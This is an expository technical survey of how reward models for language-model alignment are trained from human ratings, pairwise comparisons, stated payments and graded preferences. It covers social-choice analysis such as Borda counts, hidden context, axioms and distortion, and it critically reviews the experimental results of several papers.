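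### Asking raters what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum tested whether raters can report preference strength by asking them about money. Raters saw two responses, chose the better one, and stated the most they would be happy to pay to get it instead of the other. The reward is then trained on

$$
L_{\text{payment}}=\bigl(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)-w\bigr)^2
$$

where $w$ is the stated payment. An improvement worth \$5 counts as much as five improvements worth \$1 each. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough data, maximising this reward selects the best available model, provided that payments equal differences in value.

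Their dataset contains over 25,000 judgements of pairs from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. Five raters made them, some undergraduates and others freelancers with experience of such work. The raters reported that stating a payment added 6 to 10% to the time per pair. In some of the judgements, they stated the value relative to a reference improvement instead of in dollars.

Only one rater judged each training pair. On a small separate set that several raters judged, their agreement was about 67%. In one example with a high payment of 6.34, a question about data structures received one full answer and one response that was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In an example with a payment of 0.13, both responses explained "nuclear family" accurately, but one was more formal and informative.

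To test whether payments contain information that comparisons lack, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on payments and another with DPO on choices alone, then used both to predict payments for held-out pairs. The model trained on payments had 55.92% lower squared error. This shows that the payments aren't pure noise and that the rewards learned from choices don't match them. But the DPO model wasn't trained on payments, so it couldn't learn how reward differences correspond to money. A stricter test would first fit a curve that converts the DPO model's reward differences into payments. The result also doesn't show that payments are closer than win rates to what a developer cares about.

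Whitfill and Slocum's most direct evidence comes from a simpler experiment. Raters compared two models that differed on only three prompts, giving a choice and a payment for each prompt, and then said which model they preferred overall. Training on payments favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on choices. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, of which payments were right in 44 and choices in 16, with both counted as right when the rater was indifferent. The overall preference tests whether payments for separate prompts add up as the method assumes. Whitfill and Slocum piloted several designs and expanded this one after promising results, which may make the advantage of payments look larger than it is.

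In another experiment, an existing reward model replaced the raters. Training on its exact reward differences gave a policy with a 50% higher average reward than training on only the order of the rewards, and it did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. Differences are clearly useful when they are exact and come from the same source that later evaluates the policy, but human payments are neither exact nor from that source.

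The final experiment used the human payments to train a language model with 7 billion parameters:

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with raters' choices | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Agreement, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Agreement, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Agreement on differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
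| Agreement on differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the theory predicts, training on payments improves agreement on important pairs and reduces it on matters of style. But overall agreement is close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the results have no error margins. Agreement also varies widely with $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.01$, it was 50% for choices and 65% for payments, while at $\beta = 0.25$ it was 34% for both, well below chance. Training on payments never produced lower agreement than training on choices in these runs, but this variation makes the size of the benefit uncertain.

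The method also depends on three assumptions about money. One is that stated payments resemble real ones. Whitfill and Slocum cite a 2005 review of experiments that found the two usually don't differ much. If raters exaggerated all payments by the same factor, the relative sizes would stay correct. But the raters were judging answers to other people's questions, and they might exaggerate more when an answer concerns someone's health than when it concerns style.

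Another assumption is that value is linear in money, so that \$100 represents 100 times as much value as \$1. This is reasonable for sums that are small relative to a person's income. It is less certain for serious harms, where raters may state the most they think they can afford. The payments would then be too low for the harms that most need a high weight.

Finally, Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's payments by that rater's standard deviation, because a dollar means more to some people than to others. As with standardised ratings, this can erase real differences if raters saw different kinds of pairs. If one rater judged medical answers and stated payments of \$2, \$10 and \$20, while another judged minor changes of wording and stated \$0.20, \$1 and \$2, the rescaled payments are identical, so the differences between the medical answers count no more than the changes of wording.

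## Combining raters who disagree

A developer who averages ratings both assumes how much better each rater finds one response than another and decides how much that rater's view counts against other people's. Even if every rater treated the steps between categories as equal, the developer would still have to decide how to combine their ratings.

Suppose five people rate three responses to one prompt. Three of them, the majority, agree with each other, and so do the other two.

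| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (three raters) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Minority (two raters) | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Mean rating | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 |

B has the highest mean, although most of the raters prefer A.

### Whether one rater's step equals another's

Assume that each rater's numbers form an interval scale of how good that rater finds the responses. Only the zero point and the unit are then arbitrary, so we may replace rater $j$'s ratings $m_j(y)$ with $a_j+b_jm_j(y)$, where $b_j$ is positive. The total for response $y$ becomes

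$$
\sum_j a_j+\sum_j b_j\,m_j(y)
$$

If the same people rate every response, the first sum is the same for all responses and doesn't affect their order. The units $b_j$ do affect the order because they weight the raters. Averaging ratings therefore requires the step from 3 to 4 to be the same size for every rater.

Three raters place B one category below A, and two place it four categories above. B stays ahead on average unless a step for the minority is worth less than three-eighths of a step for the majority. That is a wide margin, but a smaller lead could easily depend on the size of each rater's steps. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating reward models, points out that some annotators compress a scale from 0 to 100 while others stretch it or start from a different baseline. A model that pools their scores fits an average rater who may match none of them.

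A rater who uses the whole scale may have stronger preferences or may just use numbers more freely, and we can't tell which from the ratings. Standardising each rater's scores treats all these differences as habits of using the scale. In the example, it gives A 0.34, B 0.55 and C −0.89. B's lead over A falls from 1.0 to 0.21, while A's lead over C rises from 0.8 to 1.23. Giving everyone's ratings the same spread corrects measurements, but it is also a decision about how much influence each rater has. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that money offers a natural calibration across raters, but they rescale the payments, which involves the same decision.

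Pairwise comparisons don't require raters to share a unit. Each rater compares only their own impressions, so neither $a_j$ nor $b_j$ can change the choice. A beats B by 60% to 40%, but each minority rater's gap of four categories counts no more than each majority rater's gap of one.

### The hidden-context theorem

B can still come out ahead in comparisons once C is included. A beats each rival 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 0.7. This average is the *Borda count*, after the eighteenth-century voting theorist Jean-Charles de Borda. For $n$ responses it is

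$$
B(y)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{z\ne y}p(y,z)
$$

where $p(y,z)$ is the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $z$.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count. The paper uses *hidden context* to mean anything that influences the raters' choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as a rater's identity or the criterion the rater had in mind.

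The proof uses the condition that holds where the comparison loss is lowest. For every response $y$,

$$
\sum_{z\ne y}\sigma\bigl(r(y)-r(z)\bigr)=\sum_{z\ne y}p(y,z)
$$

The left side contains the win rates that the model predicts, and the right side contains the actual ones. The model therefore predicts every response's average win rate correctly, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. Since a higher reward always means a higher predicted average, the rewards and the Borda counts rank the responses in the same order.

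In the example, the fitted rewards are 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. The model predicts that A beats B 42% of the time and beats C 78% of the time, which gives the correct average win rate for A of 60%. But A beats B in 60% of their comparisons, so the model predicts the wrong winner for that pair. The misfit comes entirely from pooling people with different preferences, since no rater made an error or contradicted themselves.

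The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that all pairs are compared equally often, and that the reward model can give each response any reward. It also needs the loss to have a minimum, which a small penalty on large rewards guarantees without changing the result. Real reward models meet these conditions only roughly. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the underlying equation back to Zermelo and extend the theorem to responses drawn at random from any distribution. A response's Borda count is then the chance that it beats another random draw.

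The outcome therefore depends on which responses the developer samples. With the five raters, B leads only if C makes up more than a fifth of the draws. If a language model produces four near-copies of A for every one B and one C, C's share is a sixth, and A gets the highest reward even though the raters' preferences are the same. Halpern and colleagues consider this problem realistic because language models often give the same answer in many wordings. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) report in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that Procaccia and colleagues showed in 2025 that reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can make rewards robust to near-copies.

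### How the Borda count differs from the mean

Siththaranjan and colleagues contrast this result with least-squares regression on the values raters report, which gives the mean regardless of the hidden context. The contrast depends on the reported values sharing a unit, an assumption that is disputed for ratings from 1 to 5.

The Borda count is also an average. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it replaces each rater's value for a response with the response's position among that rater's values. With three responses, a rater's favourite gets 1, the next 0.5 and the last 0. Responses A, B and C get 1, 0.5 and 0 from the majority and 0, 1 and 0.5 from the minority, so their averages are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. Pooled comparisons replace equal steps between categories with equal steps between ranks, and these steps are the same size for every rater.

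| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 | B |
| Borda count | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | B |
| Median rating | 4 | 3 | 2 | A |
| Rivals beaten by a majority | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |

The last row is the *Copeland rule*. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers apply it, often without saying so, when they reduce several raters' choices to a majority vote before fitting the reward model.

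The mean and the Borda count agree on the winner here, but they can differ. Suppose the majority had rated A, B and C 5, 3 and 2, and the minority had rated them 2, 4 and 3. Every comparison would have the same result as before, so B would still win the Borda count, but A would have the higher mean, 3.8 to B's 3.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of the means from comparisons, even with unlimited data. This result applies to a single prompt, unlike the impossibility results for a single set of preferences, which concerned trade-offs between prompts.

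They also show that the two orders match if raters' deviations from the mean are independent and have the same distribution for every response, provided a technical requirement that excludes unusual distributions is met. This condition resembles Thurstone's assumption of equal spreads. It fails for the five raters, who agree about C but are sharply divided about A.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but very harmful to those who need the grant. A mean of the true values would favour mentioning it. But they also warn that giving more weight to extreme preferences can be dangerous, since the people with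 the strongest feelings aren't always those with the greatest need.

Raters can exploit either rule. If two of the three majority raters falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's Borda count falls to 0.5 and A wins. With mean ratings, the three can get the same result by giving A a 5 and B a 1.

The two methods can lead to different policies even when they agree on the order. If the starting model produces A, B and C equally often and the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 1, the Bradley–Terry rewards result in probabilities of 0.38, 0.51 and 0.11, while the mean ratings result in 0.24, 0.65 and 0.11.

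### Learning a distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model gives each response a range of possible values instead of one number. In one version, the network estimates a mean $\mu$ and a spread $s$, and the loss when a rater chooses $y_c$ over $y_r$ is

$$
-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y_c)-\mu(y_r)}{\sqrt{s(y_c)^2+s(y_r)^2}}\right)
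$$

This is Thurstone's Case III, with a network supplying the scale values and spreads. Another version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced values.

They tested the idea on Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite criterion, so that the prompt wouldn't reveal which criterion applied. When the version with a mean and a spread was trained on the combined data, the responses explained 53% of the variation in value. When it was trained on a single criterion, the responses explained 89% for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness. The lower figure for the combined data revealed the disagreement, even though the data didn't label which criterion each comparison used.

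The team then used pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response in 25.1% of pairs. The ten-value model did so in 32.1%, but the rate fell to 13.4% when the team scored each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution. With this scoring, accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. The improvement came from the cautious scoring rule, under which doing badly on one criterion is almost enough to rule a response out. The team didn't train a policy on any of these reward models.

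The learned means are not mean ratings. With the five raters, the Case III version can match all three win rates arbitrarily closely by giving B and C almost the same mean with tiny spreads, and A a slightly higher mean with a huge spread. A then has the highest estimated mean, although its mean rating is a full category below B's and the cautious rule would choose B.

The distributions also don't show who holds which view. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, argue that this matters for tasks with several steps. If one group likes step 1 and another likes step 2, both get something from the sequence, but if the same group likes both steps, the other gets nothing. The distributions for each step are the same in both cases. Their alternative learns a set of reward functions without group labels. It repeatedly shuffles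 the comparisons and goes through them in order, discarding candidate functions that get a comparison wrong unless all the remaining candidates do. Each ordering favours a different compatible set of opinions. A developer still has to decide which function to use for which user.

### Axioms for combining preferences

Social choice theorists study methods of collective decision and judge them by *axioms*, or conditions that a reasonable method should meet. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) examines two. *Pareto optimality* means that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. *Pairwise majority consistency* means that if the majority's choices between pairs of responses form a consistent ranking, the rewards follow that ranking.

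The five raters' majority choices rank A first, B second and C third. Bradley–Terry puts B first, so it violates majority consistency. Whether this is a fault depends on whether three mild preferences should outweigh two strong ones. Violating Pareto optimality is harder to defend. The Borda count never does so, but Ge and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry can when the reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features.

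Hollender and Kraiczy explain how this can happen with even one rater. Suppose the rater's value for a response is half of feature 1 plus all of feature 2, and the three responses have features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01). The rater slightly prefers the third to the second. If the total size of the weights is limited, training puts almost all the weight on feature 1, because that feature separates the first response from the other two. The third response then gets a lower reward than the second. With several raters, this can happen without an explicit limit, because large weights increase the training loss when raters disagree about the same comparison.

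Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem can persist in more flexible models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with bounded weights. They also show that weighted sums regain Pareto optimality under idealised data, in which the differences between compared responses are equally large and point evenly in all directions, but majority consistency can still fail.

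Ge and colleagues instead construct a rule that satisfies both axioms. The rule fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some weighted sum could put there without overruling any unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm with fewer violations of both axioms than linear Bradley–Terry on synthetic and real data. These results apply most directly to reward models with frozen features. Large groups of raters are rarely unanimous, so Hollender and Kraiczy consider Pareto optimality more relevant when the "raters" are a few principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

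### How much average value comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average user value can be lost by using comparisons. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value that any permitted policy could achieve to the average value that the method achieves. They assume that every user's values lie between 0 and 1, and that a user prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(v(y)-v(z)))$, where a larger $\kappa$ means that users more reliably choose what they value more.

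With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$
\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}
$$

If users choose the worst possible response over the best 1% of the time, $\kappa$ is 4.6 and the bound is 2.34. Suppose 19% of users give one special response a value of 1 and all others 0, while the rest give the special response 0 and all others 0.1. Every pair then splits about evenly, because the minority chooses the special response consistently enough to offset the larger group's less consistent choices against it. The special response has more than twice the average value of any other, but the comparisons are not enough to identify it.

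*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves this bound. It uses no reward model and searches for a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time. Without a limit on drift, RLHF's distortion always exceeds the bound but is at most its square, or 5.5 in this case. With a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with $\kappa$. This can happen when most comparisons involve a popular response that the policy can rarely give. The rewards then fit those comparisons well and may misorder the responses the policy has to choose between. If developers don't draw the two responses in a pair independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit.

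The guarantee depends on raters making errors, because they make fewer when their preferences are stronger. If the five raters never make errors, Nash learning always gives A, which has a mean rating of 2.8, even though B's is 3.8. If we instead convert their ratings to values from 0 to 1 and they choose with a $\kappa$ of 4.6, the majority, who mildly prefer A, sometimes choose B, while the minority, who strongly prefer B, almost always choose it. B then beats A 54% of the time, so Nash learning gives B.

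This brings back the problem of comparing people. Gölz and colleagues use the same $\kappa$ for all users, so a more careful rater looks like one with stronger preferences. If the majority's $\kappa$ were twice as high, A would beat B 55% of the time, even though nobody's values had changed.

### Serving groups separately

A developer who can give different users different responses can avoid part of the conflict. Giving A to the majority and B to the minority produces a mean rating of 4.4, compared with 3.8 when everyone gets B.

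*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the distortion bound to groups that may overlap, such as parents and people who work from home. Its algorithm learns from one comparison per user and chooses responses according to the user's groups. Brodkey and colleagues tested it on comparisons simulated from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-off of six groups, the average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning on the whole population. Choosing coffees at random gave 1.12, so the worst-off group did worse under a single learned policy than under random choice. The test used rescaled ratings as the true values, so even this test of comparisons relies on ratings being comparable between people.

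### When each rule is defensible

The choice between these rules depends partly on why a developer consults raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, provide evidence about some fact, or have authority to decide as representatives of the public.

If raters stand in for the designers, disagreement is mostly noise, and averaging or discarding outliers makes sense. HelpSteer2's rule of keeping the three closest ratings would remove the two minority raters from the example and leave means of 4, 3 and 2. That is reasonable if those two misunderstood the guidelines, but not if they were entitled to a say. For factual questions, Coyne considers a majority vote defensible, citing the classical argument that many independent judges are collectively reliable if each is more likely to be right than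 wrong. If the question is what a community thinks, the developer should preserve the proportion of raters who hold each view.

The mean has a separate ethical justification when raters report how much they benefit. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends adding up users' utilities on the grounds that doing so follows from widely accepted axioms. On this utilitarian view, the minority's strong dislike of A should count for more than the majority's mild preference for it. The argument supports averaging benefits, so a developer who averages ratings also has to show that equal steps on the rating scale represent equal benefits for different people.

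The Borda count suits a developer who must give everyone the same response, has no reliable measure of how strongly people feel, and wants something broadly acceptable. It gives equal weight to each one-place difference in a person's ranking, and it is fair only if the set of responses being compared is fair. Halpern and colleagues describe the usual criticism that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones that people love or hate.

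Majority rule is easier to justify when raters exercise authority, particularly if they vote on many issues and those who lose one vote can win others. Coyne argues that raters have such authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to follow their decisions. Contractors hired for their availability don't meet these conditions.

Separate models for each group are easiest to defend when people legitimately want different things and each response mainly affects the user who asked, as with tone or length. They are much harder to defend for factual accuracy or for instructions that could harm others, since a group's preference doesn't make a false answer true or give its members a right to endanger other people. Coyne therefore recommends splitting judgements into dimensions and choosing, for each one, the raters and the rule for combining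 their ratings.

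## What experiments found with ratings, comparisons and graded comparisons

Comparisons avoid assuming equal steps between rating categories, but they lose information about how strongly people feel. To find out which matters more in practice, researchers need ratings and comparisons of the same responses, and few have collected both.

### An early test with translations

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, asked university students to judge 400 pairs of German-to-English translations of public talks. The translations in each pair were similar in length but different in quality. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations one at a time from 1 to 5, and 14 students chose the better translation in each pair or stated no preference.

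| Measure | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Agreement of raters with their own earlier judgements | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Rank correlation of the learned reward with translation errors | −0.22 | −0.13 |
| Translation quality after training (27.0 before) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

The first two rows give Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement. People agreed with each other about equally well in both formats. Standardising each person's ratings raised the agreement to 0.28, so some of the disagreement came from differences in how people used the scale. People were somewhat more consistent with themselves when they compared, but with so few participants the difference was not statistically significant. They also found comparing slightly easier. Those who rated had trouble weighing different kinds of error against each other, while those who compared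 had trouble choosing between translations that were similar or similarly bad.

Kreutzer and colleagues then trained one reward model on the standardised, averaged ratings with squared error and another on the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. They tested both on other translations by correlating the reward with the number of edits needed to reach a reference translation, where −1 would be perfect. The model trained on ratings did better, although neither was good.

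The same gap appeared when automatic scores replaced the human judgements (−0.26 against −0.13), so human inconsistency can't fully explain it. Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that the reward models overfitted the small dataset, especially those trained on comparisons. The dataset provided 800 targets for squared error but only 400 for the Bradley–Terry loss. About 80% of the training batches came from 90,000 other translations with automatic scores, which makes it harder to attribute the result to the human judgements.

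Finally, the team used each reward model to train a translation system by reinforcement learning. The last row of the table shows each system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings had a small but statistically significant advantage of 0.3 points. Averaging therefore worked here despite the doubts about equal steps. However, the test measured closeness to a single reference translation, which isn't the same as quality to a reader.

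### The same responses, rated and compared

HelpSteer2-Preference, published in 2024, allows a similar test with chat responses. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model on either the ratings or the comparisons. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 tasks in four categories, each with a better and a worse response.

| Training | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
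|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley–Terry, weighted by grade | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Ratings first, then weighted Bradley–Terry | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

Ratings beat plain comparisons by 1.5 points overall, but plain comparisons did better on reasoning. Giving more weight to pairs where raters graded the preference as stronger cut the overall gap to 0.3 points. That difference means little, because with this many tasks each score has a standard error of about half a point. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than whether the training loss uses all the information from raters.

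The best results came from training on ratings and then on comparisons. The last row adds a step that moves the network's weights further in the direction the second stage of training had moved them. The team tried nearly 30 values for the size of this step, so some of the final 0.4 points may be luck.

The raters in this dataset rated both responses before comparing them. Someone who has just rated one response 4 and the other 2 is unlikely to prefer the one rated 2. The comparisons therefore aren't independent of the ratings, so the two formats may look more alike here than they would with separate groups of raters. The comparisons still added information, because raters often preferred one of two equally rated responses. Converting ratings into comparisons can't recover those preferences, and Wang and colleagues report that converted data worked relatively poorly in their early experiments.

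Wang and colleagues also trained models that take both responses as input and output which is better. None scored above 90.0, and those trained to write out the raters' reasons did worse than one trained only on the choice. The researchers suspect this task is harder because the model has to evaluate two responses at once.

### How graded comparisons bring arbitrary numbers back

A grade such as "much better" contains some information about preference strength, but a training loss needs numbers. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways developers have supplied them. In each formula below, $d$ is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.

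$$
\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{margin}}&=-\log\sigma(d-m)\\
L_{\text{weighted}}&=-w\log\sigma(d)\\
L_{\text{soft}}&=-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d)
\end{aligned}
$$

Meta's developers tried the margin loss for Llama 2, setting $m$ to 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". Wang and colleagues introduced the weighted loss, setting $w$ to 3, 2 or 1. Apple's developers used the soft-label loss, in which each grade stands for a probability $p$ that the chosen response is better, for example 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65.

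A soft label $p$ sets the fitted distance $d$ directly, because the loss is lowest when $d=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The four probabilities give distances of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. If the developer chose 0.99 instead of 0.95 for the top grade, its distance would rise from 2.94 to 4.60 with no change in the raters' judgments.

Adding a margin to the Bradley–Terry loss increases the distance between the scores of better and worse responses. Suppose raters choose the response without a factual error in 90% of pairs where only one response has an error. Without a margin, the distance that minimizes the loss is 2.20. It rises to 3.10 if every pair has a margin of 1, and to 5.08 if every pair has a margin of 3.

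Weights in the loss act like extra votes. Suppose 70 raters call response A "much better" than B and 30 call B "slightly better". With weights of 3 and 1, this counts as 210 votes to 30, which raises the distance between A and B from 0.85 to 1.95. Weighting therefore recovers some of the preference strength that plain comparisons discard, but the developer decides that one strong preference equals three weak ones. If the developer chose a weight of 10 for the top grade instead, the distance would be 3.15.

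All three methods thus reintroduce the problem with averaged ratings, because the raters supply only the order of the grades and the developer chooses the spacing between them. In Wang and colleagues' tests, margins and plain Bradley–Terry both scored 91.5 overall when training started from scratch. This is evidence against only one set of margins on one dataset, and a different spacing might have worked better.

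### Learning the boundaries between grades

Afsharrad and colleagues estimate the spacing from the data. Their method adapts the ordered probit model for ratings, with a logistic curve and with the difference between two rewards in place of a single latent quality. Let $d$ now be the reward of response 1 minus that of response 2, and let $a_k$ and $b_k$ be the thresholds below and above grade $k$. The probability of that grade is

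$$
P(\text{grade }k)=\sigma(b_k-d)-\sigma(a_k-d)
$$

As in the ordinal loss for ratings, training adjusts the thresholds together with the reward network.

Seven grades, from −3 to 3 with 0 for a tie, need six thresholds. Suppose they are −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and response 1 is ahead by 2. The model then predicts "much better" with probability 27%, "better" with 35%, "slightly better" with 20% and a tie with 11%, which leaves 8% for the grades that favour response 2. These thresholds are symmetric around zero, so swapping the two responses only flips the sign of the grade. Afsharrad and colleagues tried versions with and without this constraint, and the symmetric version usually worked better.

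The method still assumes that the same thresholds and the same amount of noise apply to every prompt and rater, and it still relies on the logistic curve to set the unit. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model places every training pair between the right thresholds, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number greater than 1 lowers the loss further. They therefore penalise large thresholds, so the unit also depends on the strength of this penalty, which they tuned separately for each model and dataset.

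They compared this method with the margin, weighted and soft-label losses on two datasets, HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3, using three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The next table gives accuracy in per cent on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, another benchmark of pairs. The columns for older methods show the best result from those three losses.

| Data and base model | RewardBench, best older method | RewardBench, symmetric thresholds | RM-Bench, best older method | RM-Bench, symmetric thresholds |
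|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 (margin) | 84.3 | 65.7 (margin) | 65.1 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 80.0 (weighted) | 77.9 | 63.0 (weighted) | 64.7 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 80.7 (soft) | 76.8 | 62.7 (soft) | 63.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 80.5 (soft) | 80.7 | 67.3 (weighted) | 67.6 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 75.6 (weighted) | 74.9 | 62.0 (margin) | 60.1 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 73.0 (weighted) | 76.4 | 60.9 (margin) | 61.5 |

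An older method beats symmetric thresholds in three of the six settings on RewardBench and two of the six on RM-Bench. The table therefore doesn't support Afsharrad and colleagues' description of their methods as consistently matching or exceeding the older ones. (In one of the two RM-Bench settings, another of their losses, which penalises every threshold on the wrong side of $d$, scored 0.1 points higher than the older methods.) But a developer has to choose one method in advance, and no older method is best in every setting. Averaged over the six settings, symmetric thresholds score 78.5% on RewardBench, against 76.8% for the weighted loss, the best older method. On RM-Bench they average 63.8%, against 62.8% for margins, the best older method there. Learned thresholds thus look like a reasonable default with a small average advantage.

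The noise tests suggest how much chance affects these scores. Afsharrad and colleagues moved a share of the training grades one step up or down at random. Accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3% with the original grades, and 82.8%, 82.9%, 80.8% and 84.6% with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the grades moved. The scores vary by almost four points but don't consistently fall as more grades are moved, and each comes from a single training run. Many of the differences in the table are no larger than this variation.

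The team calls this noise a systematic shift and says the thresholds absorb systematic bias. However, each grade was equally likely to move in either direction, so there was no consistent bias to absorb. A test of bias would make every grade more extreme, as a rater who always exaggerates would. Moving a grade by one step also never reverses a preference, since "slightly better" becomes either a tie or "better", so the noise should have little effect on a benchmark that checks only which response scores higher. Replacing labels with random grades did more damage. Accuracy fell to 80.4% with a quarter of the labels replaced, to 75.7% with half replaced and to 53.2%, close to guessing, with all of them replaced.

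Two further results favour learned thresholds, but both need qualification. The method made 282 errors on RewardBench, while plain Bradley–Terry made 433, and its average error was 0.50 reward units rather than 3.83. Part of the second difference may simply reflect smaller rewards, because the penalty on thresholds also keeps rewards small. Dividing every reward by ten would make the average error ten times smaller without correcting any rankings.

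Afsharrad and colleagues also tested how well the method predicts the grade itself on 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs. It was exactly right for 29.7% and within one grade for 72.5%. They also fitted thresholds to reward models already trained with the older losses, and the best of these reached 16.1% and 48.7%. These models are a weak baseline, because about 22% of pairs in the full dataset are ties and another 33% are graded "slightly better", so always predicting a tie would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one grade about 55% of the time. The older models probably did so badly because the team fitted the thresholds to the models' training pairs, where reward differences tend to be larger than on new pairs. The method's learned thresholds beat always predicting a tie, so they capture some information about preference strength.

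### Treating a grade as a share of people

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, offer a justification for the soft-label loss. They assign each grade a number from 0 to 1 and assume that the expected value of this number equals the share of people who prefer response 1. If 70% of people prefer response 1, graders limited to 0, 0.5 and 1 could meet this condition by choosing 0.5 in 60% of cases and 1 in the other 40%.

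Under this assumption, finer grades have the same average as plain choices but less noise. When 70% of people prefer response 1, the variance is 0.21 for a plain choice and 0.06 for the three-grade label, and it can be as low as 0.02 with grades of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The expected loss is the same in all three cases because the soft-label loss is linear in the label. Liu and colleagues prove that labels with less noise in this sense reduce the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a class of models can fit random noise. This gives a better guarantee for performance on new data.

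The method depends on raters using grades to express win rates. Liu and colleagues suggest changing the instructions to say, for example, that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. Raters would then predict a win rate instead of reporting how much better one response is. Under these instructions, correcting an obvious spelling mistake should get the highest grade, because almost everyone would prefer the corrected version. The method estimates win rates more efficiently, but it doesn't measure how strongly people prefer a response.

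The experiments confirm the theory under ideal conditions. Liu and colleagues used a large reward model to set the "true" share for each pair and sampled labels that met the assumption exactly. They trained two small reward models on each kind of label, with five runs each, and tested them on RewardBench.

| Training labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
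| Plain choice | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three grades | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The exact share | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from allowing ties. Going from three grades to five added 0.8 points for one model and almost nothing for the other. No human graded these pairs, so the results show what finer grades could achieve if people used them without bias. HelpSteer2-Preference, by contrast, prohibited ties to make raters look harder for differences. Liu and colleagues report that Meta collected four grades of preference for Llama 3, then merged the top two and discarded pairs with the other grades before training.

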